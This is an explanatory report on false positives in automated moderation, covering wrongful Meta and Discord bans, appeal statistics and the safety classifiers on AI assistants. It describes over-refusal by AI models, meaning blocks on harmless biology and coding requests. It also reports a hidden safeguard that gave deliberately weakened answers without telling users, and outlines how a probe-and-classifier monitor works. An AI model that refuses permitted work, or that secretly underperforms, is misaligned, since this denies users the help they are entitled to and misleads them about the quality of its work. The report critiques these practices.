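| Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth group | Child exploitation material, after hackers had seized her accounts | Identity documents and messages to Meta staff achieved nothing | Recovered after the New York Times intervened | Constantin |
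| Diego Urbina, aged 19 | Child sexual exploitation | Refused within minutes | Reversed after the broadcaster ABC7 contacted Meta | TechRound |
| Talon Doak, a musician | Child sexual exploitation and nudity | No answer after about 130 days | Still waiting | CTV News |
| Madison Archer, a beautician | Child sexual exploitation, after she posted a video of herself with her daughter | Refused | Restored after Australia's ABC News contacted Meta | SmarterArticles |

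All three people who got their accounts back did so after a news organisation stepped in. Meta's ordinary appeals had failed them, though a second look cleared them. Journalists tend to report the cases they helped to resolve, so the table may leave out bans that Meta corrected by itself.

A widely repeated case from September 2026 is less certain. The Canadian Press' *Canadian says Meta won’t let her talk to a human* (2026) is the original report on Jasmine Ault of Toronto, whose accounts Meta shut down on September 24, including one that was 20 years old and one for her dog. She could reach only AI chatbots, which did not solve the problem, and Meta had not yet replied to the news agency's questions.

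Other details come from a separate CBC News report, which SmarterArticles summarises. Ault spent about 26 hours trying to appeal, although Meta had closed her case within minutes. She then paid US$14.99 for Meta Verified, a subscription she believed would get her human support. It connected her to another chatbot, which told her she had reached her limit of support interactions. The only explanation Meta gave was that her Facebook account "doesn't follow our rules".

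The ban was not necessarily a false positive. Ault thinks a hacker may have been targeting her, because the account's records showed suspicious logins shortly before Meta shut it down. If a hacker did post something harmful, the classifier may have correctly flagged the post, and Meta may have wrongly held Ault responsible for it. Without a stated reason for the ban, she cannot tell whether to argue that the classifier made a mistake or that someone else used her account.

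Meta rejects the suggestion that AI has made its moderation worse. Its spokesman told the New York Times that the new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations, and that older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. If those figures are right, the new tools spare 13 of every 100 people whom human staff would have wrongly penalised. That is an improvement, but the other 87 still need appeals that work. The figures also don't show whether mistaken bans fell as much as mistaken removals of single posts.

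Michael McConnell, a member of the Oversight Board, which reviews some of Meta's moderation decisions, has made a similar complaint about appeals. In a statement quoted in Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook’s AI* (2026), he called the disabling of accounts "unexplained" and wrote that users often either cannot appeal or find the process opaque or impractical.

### The penalty and the handling

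At both Discord and Meta, most of the anger was about what happened after the flag. Discord could tolerate matching errors, and perhaps users could too, as long as the errors led to a short pause. Meta's users complained about instant refusals, missing reasons and having no one to talk to. They couldn't have known what score a classifier had given their account, or how close it was to the threshold. This concern with consequences fits the home alarm study, where people wanted fewer false alarms from a system that called the police than from one that sent a text.

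The stated reason for a wrongful suspension also affects how much harm it does. A user suspended for child exploitation loses the same access as one suspended for spam, but also has to wonder what the police or an employer might hear. A platform can reduce this harm without changing its classifier, for example by describing an unreviewed match as an automated check in progress and making the accusation only after a person has confirmed it.

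These cases are still a biased sample. People with mild penalties or quick corrections have little reason to contact a journalist, and nobody appears to have surveyed Discord users whose uploads were only paused. The bug does allow a rough comparison, because it changed the penalty but not the matching. A survey of users who received each penalty would have measured how much of the resentment came from the ban.

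### Reasons, reviewers and appeals

Giving a reason for a removal or ban can persuade people that the decision was right, as it apparently did for Reddit users who learned of a rule they had broken. It can also help people who did nothing wrong to prove it. If a Discord user had been told "Your image resembles known abuse material", they would have known to point out that the picture was a chessboard. A message like "your account doesn't follow our rules" gives the user nothing specific to dispute. The Reddit survey is much better evidence for the first benefit than for the second, because it did not separate mistaken removals from justified ones.

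Giving people a reason for a wrongful removal or ban will not necessarily make them less angry. Conte knew exactly what Meta had accused her of, and the accusation itself hurt her. Explaining a real mistake may even increase resentment by showing how superficial the system's check was.

Evidence is mixed on whether people trust a decision more because a human made it. Facebook users in the study by Pan and colleagues rated paid contractors only slightly above an algorithm, and the difference could be due to chance. The stronger argument for human review is that it may catch errors the software would repeat. Archer was sure that a person would have seen she was not exploiting her own child.

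To catch the first check's mistakes on appeal, the second check has to fail for different reasons. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless posts. A second check with the same error rate but unrelated errors would clear 98 of every 100 wrongly flagged people who appealed. The same model looking at the same post again would clear almost none of them. A human who has ten seconds and sees only the flagged image may do little better, while a separate AI system with access to the login history might detect that a hacker had taken over the account.

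Platforms must also make sure that a reviewer's decision is applied to the account. Discord already had human reviewers, and they correctly cleared people, but a bug kept the bans in place. An audit of only the reviewers' decisions would have missed this problem.

EFF, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, is a digital rights group that published eight recommendations on automated moderation in July 2026. It wants human moderators to decide appeals promptly, and users to be able to supply context. It also asks companies to do the following:

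- use automation to help human moderators, not replace them
- disclose when and how they use it
- audit it regularly for bias, with particular attention to less-resourced languages, marginalized groups and conflict zones
- assess the effects of their moderation on human rights and publish the results
- hold outside suppliers to the same standards

The other two recommendations are that lawmakers should not mandate automated moderation and should not dictate platforms' design choices in order to favour or disfavour particular speech.

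Having humans decide every appeal would be expensive on the largest platforms. Suppose a service handles 100 billion items in a quarter, removes 1% of them, and receives appeals against 5% of the removals. At two minutes each, those 50 million appeals would take about 1.7 million hours, or the full-time work of roughly 3,700 people for that quarter. Such a service might reasonably start human review with appeals against account bans and accusations of serious crimes, which are much rarer than removals of single posts and do far more damage when wrong.

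Human review also burdens the reviewers. EFF acknowledges in the first part of its series that automation can spare moderators from looking at horrific material for little pay. An appeal system that shows every disputed image to a person returns some of that work to moderators.

Even a well-designed appeal may not improve people's opinion of the system. *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) compared several forms of appeal with no appeal in an online experiment. None of the designs made people see the automated decision as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or feel more in control. In their appeals, people disputed the particular decision, but some also objected to the use of automation, to the system's inconsistency or to content moderation itself.

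Dietvorst and colleagues tested forecasts that people could adjust themselves, whereas an appeal only lets people ask someone else to change a decision. If they expect a refusal, being able to appeal gives them little reason to feel in control. An appeal that visibly succeeds could have a different effect. Platforms owe people a way to correct errors even if it doesn't improve their opinion of the platform.

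### Apologies and compensation

Discord's apology was fuller than most. Vishnevskiy apologized under his own name. The support team explained the bug, admitted it should have caught the problem sooner, and acknowledged that the explanation would not satisfy the people affected. It also promised better safeguards and invited anyone still having trouble to reply.

The Windows Central writer, who uses Discord daily, gave the company credit for addressing the problem but thought such incidents shake confidence in automated moderation. Users on X attached a note to the announcement disputing the claim that Discord had restored everyone. If even a few people were still locked out, they would have learned from that claim that Discord had overlooked them a second time, so a company needs to check that a repair is complete before saying so in an apology.

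The apology's effect on trust is unknown because nobody measured trust before and after, and because the apology arrived together with restored accounts and an explanation. Discord could have sent half of the affected users a personal apology and the other half a plain notice of restoration, then later compared how many in each group were still active. That would have isolated the apology's effect, although people might object to an experiment that withholds an apology from half of the affected users.

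Meta's apology to Archer suggests a limit to how far an apology can repair trust. The company said it was sorry that it had got her case wrong and that she had been unable to use Instagram "for a while". By then she had lost access to a business account built over nine years, and her own appeal had failed. When a company apologizes only after a reporter contacts it, the person it harmed may reasonably conclude that it acted because of the publicity.

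There is even less evidence that compensation repairs trust. The Amsterdam court awarded Mekić $1.87 for part of a subscription. That was all he had asked for, but it doesn't show what payment would have satisfied him. Doak's losses were larger, because he had been without his business account for more than four months when he spoke to CTV News. Restoring an account does not bring back customers who went elsewhere in the meantime.

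Money could therefore be a fair remedy for measurable losses, even if it does little for trust. It would also give the platform a financial reason to prevent errors. At a flat $50 for each wrongful ban, Discord's bug would have cost it about $420,000. A flat payment would be easy to administer, but it would undercompensate someone like Hanson, whose business had nearly a million followers, and overcompensate someone who hardly used the account. It also wouldn't correct a false accusation. For that, a written statement that the person broke no rule might help more.

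### Why overturned appeals do not measure the error rate

Platforms and regulators often publish the share of disputed decisions that reviews reversed. In the European Union, users can take a dispute to an independent settlement body certified under the Digital Services Act. The European Commission reported that in the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about content on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

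Only a tiny fraction of the people affected by removals take a dispute to an outside body. They are unusually determined and probably have better cases than most, so the reversals don't show that half of all removals were wrong. Some reversals also have nothing to do with the merits, because Appeals Centre Europe, one of the bodies, can rule for the user by default when a platform fails to supply the disputed content.

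The overturn rate depends on who appeals and how well reviewers judge the appeals, as well as on how many removals were wrong. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 900 of them (9%) by mistake, and its reviewers never reinstate a post that deserved removal.

| Wrongly treated authors who appeal | Other authors who appeal | Mistakes that reviewers correct | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | All | 66% |
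| 20% | 5% | All | 28% |
| 20% | 5% | Half | 14% |
| 2% | 5% | All | 4% |

The classifier is equally accurate in every row. In the top row, most appeals succeed because nearly everyone whose content was rightly removed accepts the decision. In the third row, the overturn rate is low because the reviewers repeat half of the mistakes. A platform could easily present that low rate as proof that its original decisions were sound. In the bottom row, most wrongly treated users have given up or never learned what happened, while people who broke the rules appeal out of habit. A platform could move from the second row to the fourth by making appeals more discouraging, and report a sevenfold fall in its overturn rate.

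The same problem affects Meta's reversals after press inquiries. RTC89FM's repost mentions three people who told the BBC they had been permanently banned, and all three got their accounts back soon after journalists raised their cases. But the BBC had heard from more than 100 people by then and presumably chose cases that looked strong.

Relabelled samples, like those behind Meta's precision figures, are a better guide to how often removals are wrong, even though they depend on the platform's own reviewers and rules. The samples have to be random and include removals that nobody disputed, and the people judging them should not know the original decision. A sample of bans also needs to include each account's history, because a reviewer who sees only the offending post cannot tell whether the account's owner or a hacker posted it.

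Overturned appeals still help engineers find particular faults. If many successful appeals involve the same kind of picture, as Discord's would have that weekend, engineers know where to look. Each reversal also identifies someone the platform treated wrongly, so the platform can check whether that person actually got the account back.

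## AI assistants that block harmless requests

When an AI assistant's safety classifier blocks a harmless request, the user usually finds out at once because they are waiting for an answer. The block harms them less than losing an account would, since they can reword the request or ask another assistant. But someone who relies on the assistant for work may run into the same mistake many times a day.

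Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and warned that the model's safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests. Another safeguard in the same release affected far fewer requests, but users weren't told when it acted. Anthropic gave up this secrecy within about a day, while it spent months narrowing the safeguards users were told about.

### From request to fallback

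Anthropic trains its models to decline dangerous requests and also runs classifiers alongside them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes these as smaller AI systems that check both what the user asks and what the model writes. Because the classifiers are separate, Anthropic can make a model stricter or more lenient without retraining it. Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations can use, is the same model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted.

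The cybersecurity check on Fable 5 has two stages, according to SC Media. A probe looks for signs of misuse in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A classifier then decides whether to block the requests the probe flagged. Two stages can greatly reduce false positives. If the probe flagged 5% of harmless requests and the classifier wrongly confirmed a tenth of those, only 0.5% of harmless requests would be blocked. But harmful requests are also blocked only if both stages flag them, so the probe needs to flag requests even when the signs of misuse are weak.

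Text that the user didn't write can set off a classifier. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory. A programmer who asks for help with a date format could therefore trigger a cybersecurity block because of an unrelated file in the same project.

What happens after a block depends on how the user reaches the model:

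- By default, Anthropic's apps use a fallback. They send the request to a less capable Opus model, notify the user and label the answer with the name of the model that wrote it.
- If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses. The user can edit the message or send it to a weaker model.
- Software that connects to Fable through Anthropic's programming interface receives a reason for the stop but no answer, unless its developer has set up a fallback.

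Anthropic argues that falling back to Opus is a far better experience than a refusal. That is probably true for someone who wants a blood test explained, which Opus can do well, but less true for someone who chose Fable because the task was too hard for Opus. One mistaken flag can also affect hours of work, because the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back to Fable, and switching back can trigger the same block again while the original request is still in the conversation.

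Anthropic also charges users for some requests that it wrongly blocks. If a biology classifier blocks a request before Fable has written anything, Anthropic still charges for it, to discourage coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It does the same for requests about advanced AI development and for suspected distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Anthropic chose these categories because they had its lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026, so unjustified charges should be uncommon.

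### A deliberately wide safety margin

Classifiers are imprecise and score some harmful requests too low. To catch these, Anthropic sets its classifiers to also block a range of requests that are probably harmless, and it calls this range a safety margin. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch, knowing that the false positives would frustrate users.

Anthropic intentionally launched Fable with almost all biology queries blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Questions about symptoms and lab results could go to Opus instead of Fable, along with questions about dangerous viruses.

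Even so, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Most people use Fable for other things, so the average shows little about those who work in biology or security. Suppose that these specialists account for 3% of sessions:

| | Share of all sessions | Sessions with a fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists and security workers | 3% | 90% |
| Everyone else | 97% | 2% |
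| All users | 100% | 4.6% |

With these invented numbers, Anthropic could truthfully report a figure below 5% even though specialists met a fallback in nine sessions out of ten.

The average also gives a two-line chat the same weight as an afternoon of programming, although longer sessions offer more chances for a mistake. If each harmless request had a 0.1% chance of being wrongly flagged, a chat of ten requests would have a 1% chance of at least one wrongful flag, and a coding session of 200 requests would have an 18% chance. If biologists stopped using Fable, the average would fall because it would no longer include their sessions.

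The 5% includes correct flags, so it is not a false-positive rate either. Users and Anthropic may disagree about which flags are correct. Anthropic counts a false positive when a classifier flags content outside the topics it is supposed to cover. Virology is one of the covered topics, because the same knowledge can help to make a vaccine or a weapon. Blocking a vaccine researcher's question about a virus therefore counts as correct, even though the researcher is harmless.

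### An open safeguard and a hidden one

Claude Fable 5's excessive blocking became a running joke, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). One observer said the model "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Other users reported that harmless requests had triggered the safeguards and that some sessions had stopped mid-task. Constantin does not explain why they stopped, but software without a fallback would stop in this way.

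Some criticism was mild. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called Fable a "super exciting release" but thought its safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch". He hoped Anthropic could tune them over time.

Researchers reacted much more angrily to a paragraph in Fable's 319-page system card, Anthropic's report on its safety testing. In that paragraph, Anthropic said that when Fable detected certain requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, it would give a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Some of those requests would have been ones Anthropic meant to catch, so the share of traffic wrongly affected should have been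 smaller.

Several critics objected to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, who works on open AI models, found it appalling to lose access to the best models for his work "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolies.

Others objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic would keep using its top model for frontier research while sabotaging anyone else who tried, increasing the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, who formerly co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, mocked the restriction for its effects on people who use AI to study cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

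Anthropic soon told Fortune, which had published Goldman's report, that it would make the safeguard visible. It apologized, admitted it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers. But it kept the restriction, so the change did not address Howard's complaint about power. A narrow set of AI development tasks still triggers a fallback to Opus.

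| | Cybersecurity and biology safeguards | AI development safeguard at launch |
|---|---|---|
| How often it acted | In under 5% of sessions, counting every kind of fallback | On about 0.03% of traffic |
| What the user saw | A notice and an answer labelled as coming from Opus | An ordinary-looking answer from Fable |
| Main objections | Interruptions, blocks on obviously harmless questions | Deception, unequal access to AI for research |
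| Anthropic's response | Narrowed the safeguards over several months | Made the safeguard visible within about a day |

Sessions and traffic are different units, so these figures do not show exactly how much rarer the hidden safeguard was.

A safeguard that notifies users of every block wastes their time when it blocks a harmless request, but they know that any answer without a notice is Fable's real attempt. If a safeguard secretly weakens answers instead, users can't know this. Suppose Fable gives poor answers to 5% of requests for ordinary reasons. If the hidden safeguard weakens 0.03% of all answers, it causes fewer than one in 100 of the poor answers overall. For an AI developer who has 30% of their answers weakened, it causes about nine in ten. The developer can't tell which ones they are, and may spend days looking for a fault in their own code.

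Without the system card, hardly anyone would have complained, because users would have had no way of noticing.

Complaints on social media show what people object to, but not how many people share those objections. Goldman quoted prominent researchers and policy experts, who are more likely than most users to care about restrictions on AI development.

### How people react to different refusals

Experiments are better evidence of how ordinary users react. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people in the United States to each rate eight exchanges with a chatbot. Before each exchange, participants read a question and a motive to imagine having for asking it. For example, the motive for requesting classic jokes was either innocent, to compile a light-hearted coffee-table book, or malicious, to find jokes that could be reworked to offend certain groups.

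The researchers had the language model GPT-4o write five kinds of response to each question in advance:

- a full answer
- a partial answer, with general information but no usable details and no mention of declining
- a redirection, which declined but offered help with a safer related topic
- a refusal with an explanation
- a flat refusal, such as "I can't answer that"

For participants with an innocent motive, anything but a full answer was a false positive. Compared with a full answer, all four alternatives (flat refusals, explained refusals, redirections and partial answers) made people rate the chatbot as less helpful and less satisfying, and made them less willing to use it again. Flat refusals lowered these ratings the most, and partial answers lowered them by less than half as much. Explained refusals and redirections fell in between, with explained refusals doing slightly better,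 particularly on transparency.

Zheng and colleagues summarize this result as a reduction of more than 50% in negative perceptions. That figure compares how far ratings fell below those for a full answer, not how many people were annoyed.

Participants' ratings depended much more on whether the response matched their expectations than on their assigned motive. Participants assigned an innocent motive reacted less negatively to a mistaken refusal than those assigned a malicious motive did to a correct one. But this is weak evidence that real users tolerate mistakes, because Zheng and colleagues could not confirm that participants stayed in role, and someone who only imagines needing jokes for a book loses nothing when the chatbot refuses.

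Participants also preferred full answers when their motive was malicious, so a company that adjusted its safeguards only to please users would help people who want to do harm.

Partial answers were popular while Fable's hidden safeguard caused anger, even though both gave the user less than they asked for without saying so. Zheng and colleagues describe the partial answer as creating an illusion of compliance. But participants rated each response immediately and had no project that depended on it, so the experiment could not show whether they would still have liked a vague answer after relying on it and then discovering that the chatbot had withheld something.

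An assistant could avoid that problem by giving general help and saying what it has left out. Researchers have been looking for alternatives to flat refusals for some time. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which proposes a way to classify refusals, cites a 2025 paper by Yuan and colleagues on moving from "hard refusals" to "safe-completions" through training that focuses on the assistant's output.

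Zheng and colleagues tested nine language models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found that they used partial answers less often than other kinds of refusal. Reward models, which score responses during training, often ranked partial answers lowest. These language models are now outdated, but a company could still make the mistake of training its assistant on scores that don't match users' preferences.

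The five responses in the experiment did not include a fallback, in which a weaker model may answer the question in full and the user knows about the switch. The experiment therefore did not test Anthropic's claim that people prefer a fallback to a refusal, though the claim fits the finding that some help is better than none.

### Narrowing the margin

Anthropic tightened its safeguards before later relaxing them. The company suspended Fable on June 12 because of US export controls. Fable returned on July 1 with a new cybersecurity classifier, and Anthropic acknowledged that it flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

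Many users thought Fable itself had become worse. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a post on a personal technology blog, paddo (2026) recounts that an outside benchmarking company took only a day to find that the model was unchanged, but a classifier was handing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. paddo says this happened quietly, although Anthropic had promised to notify users of blocks. Some people may have missed the notices, or seen them and still judged Fable by the results.

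| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic changed | Effect on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| July 1 | Added the new cybersecurity classifier | More flags during routine coding |
| August 6 | Retrained the biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks in Anthropic's tests |
| September 1 | Released Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool |
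| November 9 | Released Fable 5.2 | Strong safeguards remained, with wider access to Mythos for vetted organisations |

For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the rules separating allowed from restricted biology content, consulted experts and retrained the classifier on new examples. The change mainly helped students, healthcare professionals and people with everyday health questions. Fable continued to send requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus, so Anthropic still considered it unusable for professional biology research.

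Anthropic has used the same figure, an 85% drop in fallbacks, for two different measures. In August, it applied the figure to all biology-related fallbacks. Anthropic's later *Made with Fable 5.1* applies it only to fallbacks on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. A professional biologist could have seen much less improvement than either description suggests.

Anthropic also gave no miss rate for the new biology classifier. It verified only that the classifier would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use research content (dual-use research has both beneficial and harmful applications). Without a miss rate, outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from better classification and how much from accepting more risk.

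The September figure has a similar problem. Part of the 60% drop came from Anthropic changing its rules to let Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, though not develop ways to exploit them. This change helps security workers as much as a more accurate classifier would, but it doesn't show that the classifier makes fewer mistakes.

The remaining blocks seem to affect ordinary programming. Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, but Mythos scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of coding tasks, while Fable scored 55.8%. When Fable's cybersecurity safeguards intervened, Opus 4.8 completed the task instead. paddo points out that these tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

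If the safeguards explain the whole gap, at least one task in 20 failed because of them. They probably interrupted more tasks, since Opus presumably solved some of the ones it took over. Chance could also explain part of the gap, because the same model can score differently when it repeats a test.

By November, Anthropic was relying more on checking who its users were. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for access to Mythos through two recently expanded verification programmes.

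OpenAI's approach is similar. According to its developer guide *Cyber Safety*, the company reroutes some requests and accepts that its system may occasionally flag legitimate activity or activity unrelated to cybersecurity. Individuals can verify their identity to keep access to advanced capabilities, and businesses can request access for a whole team. OpenAI wants very few users to need these steps.

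The problem became more pressing for OpenAI in September, when it released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the cybersecurity level it calls "Critical". OpenAI significantly strengthened its protections as a result, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company also planned to restrict the most advanced features to a small group of testers and warned that the safeguards might flag legitimate activity by mistake.

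Verifying users can reduce false positives without changing the threshold for everyone. The same suspicious question is more likely to be harmless coming from a bank's security team than from an anonymous new account. But verification requires harmless users to prove that they are harmless. A large company can easily show what it does, while a student or an independent researcher may have no credentials to offer. Location can also be an obstacle, since only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 when it launched.

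### The arguments over blocking too much

Anthropic defends its broad biology safeguards mainly by arguing that a single misuse could be catastrophic. It also argues that malicious users can present dangerous work as ordinary research, which sometimes involves pathogens or toxins. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen that causes the disease, and scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril after isolating toxic components of snake venom.

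Its other argument is that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed Fable for everyone by weeks or months. By blocking almost all biology requests, Anthropic could release the model to programmers and other users in June.

This argument is persuasive for programmers, who got a better model sooner. It is also stronger for biologists than it first appears, because they would have had to use Opus anyway if Anthropic had delayed Fable. Apart from the interruptions and charges, the fallback left them roughly where they would have been. But biologists could also compare themselves with programmers, or with the vetted organisations that had Mythos, and they were clearly worse off than either. This helps explain why a policy that did them little harm could still cause resentment.

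Critics can point to how long the exclusion lasted. In June, Anthropic expected some biomedical researchers to get special access within weeks. When Fable 5.1 launched in September, the company had enrolled the first participants in the programme and still planned to open it to the wider life sciences community.

The July classifier is harder to defend than the biology safeguards. By Anthropic's own account, the behaviour it was trained to block involved only routine defensive security work, which less capable models could also do. Programmers therefore put up with more false positives for a seemingly small gain in safety. But Anthropic developed the classifier with the government while export controls kept Fable offline, so without it programmers might have waited longer for access.

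Excessive blocking can also drive away customers. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Perla's customers are not typical, since people who use a routing service already want to be able to switch models, but they show that some users respond to false positives by looking for other models.

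If the new biology classifier in the August update catches about as many harmful requests as the old one, most of the blocks it removed added little safety. But Anthropic could not have avoided those blocks by choosing a different threshold in June, because it did not yet have a classifier that could distinguish those requests from harmful ones.

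## What repeated mistakes do to users

Users learn little about a classifier from one wrongful block, but after several they learn what to expect. Psychologists have studied this kind of learning with alarms, which make the same two kinds of error. A false alarm corresponds to a false positive, and an alarm that fails to sound in an emergency corresponds to a miss.

### How people adjust to a faulty alarm

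In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) gave 32 students two tasks to do at once. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a hard-to-read gauge, and pressed a key when the gauge left its safe range. One group had no alarm for the gauge. The other groups had an alarm that was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses. Each faulty alarm made 32 errors in 80 trials, all of one kind, and participants knew which kind to expect.

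Researchers call people's response to a sounding alarm "compliance" and their trust in a silent alarm "reliance". Misses reduced only reliance. Participants whose alarm often missed faults watched the gauge themselves and caught about 95% of the faults the alarm missed, but they did worse on the joystick task. When the alarm did sound, they responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as participants with the perfect alarm (0.41 seconds).

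False alarms damaged both people's response to the alarm and their reliance on its silence. People with no alarm responded to a real fault in 0.91 seconds, but those whose alarm gave false alarms took 1.69 seconds, probably because they stopped to check the gauge. They also kept watching the gauge while the alarm was silent, even though it never missed a fault. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to think of the whole system as unreliable. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (2014) also found that false alarms affect both responses.

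The exact times are uncertain because each group had about eight people. Participants still accepted 35% of the false alarms as real, so they didn't dismiss the alarm altogether. Results from driving simulators are also mixed. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver*, participants ignored warning sounds whether or not the sounds were fairly reliable, but the paper also cites studies in which drivers' compliance hardly varied with the false alarm rate.

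### Crying wolf in public

People are less likely to respond to warnings after repeated false alarms, but this effect is weaker and less consistent in surveys than in laboratory experiments. About three in four tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, yet people still take shelter.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, surveyed people within a month of severe weather in their area. Residents of counties with a higher share of false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action. In most areas more than half of the warnings were false, but 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at only 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale. People's estimates of how common false alarms were did not predict whether they took protective action. These results are hard to explain if people consciously count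 false alarms and act on the count, so some other difference between the counties may be partly responsible for the lower rate of protective action.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect*, surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern states and found no link between a county's actual share of false alarms and protective action. But the share was high for nearly everyone, averaging around 87%, and for about 30% of participants every recent tornado warning in the county had been false. This left little variation from which to detect a link. Lim and colleagues report that *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, which used casualty records, did find more deaths and injuries where false alarms were more common, after allowing for how frequent and strong the tornadoes were.

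Two Japanese studies of flood and rain warnings also had different results. *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings* (Watanabe, Kotani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 997 people in Kyushu and found that those who thought false alarms were common were less likely to evacuate. The effect was weaker among people who felt pleased or at ease when a flood didn't come. *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions* surveyed 419 people in Chiba and found no significant effect of perceived false alarms on protective action.

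The reason for a false alarm seems to affect how people respond. Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) concludes that false alarms generally don't stop people from responding, as long as they understand the basis for the warning. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, some described a justified warning about a storm that changed course, while others described misinformation or even a lie. A resident of Carnation, Washington, where a siren has repeatedly gone off by mistake, told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real.

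When a classifier makes a mistake, users of a social network usually don't know what triggered it, and as far as they can tell, it happened only to them. A false storm warning is easier to accept because people can see that the storm passed nearby and know that their neighbours took shelter too.

### What carries over to labels and filters

Readers can learn to ignore a warning label, as they can an alarm, because it leaves the decision to them. They can also stop looking at labels that are always right. A study cited in *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings* found that people's attention to a repeated message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures. People also click past warnings out of curiosity. In *Curiosity disturbed the cat*, 80–85% of participants uncovered a blurred image on Instagram or wanted to. A high click-through rate is therefore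 poor evidence that false positives have destroyed trust in a label.

People may also overestimate how quickly they would lose that trust. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) examined labels for AI-generated images. In focus groups, some participants expected to lose trust in the labels even if mistakes were rare, and they often considered a missing label worse than a wrong one. In a later survey, 1,354 people each saw 24 posts. Some saw correct labels, some saw labels that were wrong on a third of the posts, and some saw none. Those who saw labels tended to rely on them and took a label as a sign that the post's claim was false, although an AI-generated picture can illustrate a true story. The survey took about ten minutes and did not tell people whether each label was right, so they had little chance to learn how reliable the labels were.

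Dixon's students did have that chance, because the screen flashed green or red after every trial. Moderation rarely gives such feedback, especially for hidden posts.

The comparison with alarms is weakest for filters that remove posts or block requests, because users can't ignore these filters the way a student could ignore the alarm. Users who no longer trust a filter can only change their own behaviour, by writing differently, writing less or going elsewhere.

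The human moderators who review a classifier's flags are in a similar position to the students. In the worked example from the first section, 31% of flags were correct, while Dixon's over-sensitive alarm was right 56% of the time it sounded. Moderators who open two wrong flags for every right one may slow down or start dismissing flags out of habit. If they do, some of the harmful content that a low threshold was meant to catch could get through.

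### Theories, workarounds and silence

Users who can't see why their posts fail come up with their own explanations, which researchers call folk theories. The most common is the shadowban, a hidden restriction that platforms deny and users can't easily disprove. *The Design and Operation of Digital Platform under Sociotechnical Folk Theories* (2023) counted 94,173 suspicions of shadowbanning that 52,539 people had posted in a Reddit forum on the subject. The researchers asked a sample of these people what they thought the cause was. The most common answer, given by only 5.5%, was that they had written something controversial.

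Reddit does hide accounts and posts without notice, so some of these people were presumably right. Suspicions about Twitter had some basis too. The company denied shadowbanning and sometimes blamed bugs for restricted accounts. *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning* (Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan, 2020) collected more than 2.5 million profiles and found bugs to be a statistically unlikely explanation. Restricted accounts tended to be in groups that interacted with one another.

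People who look for a hidden penalty still want to know what happened, so they have neither forgiven the platform nor given up on it. Their theories can do harm even when wrong. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* summarises research in which creators infer that TikTok buries posts about marginalised identities or unpopular politics, and change what they post to test or evade the penalty. A creator who drops a subject for this reason gives up harmless posts that no classifier flagged.

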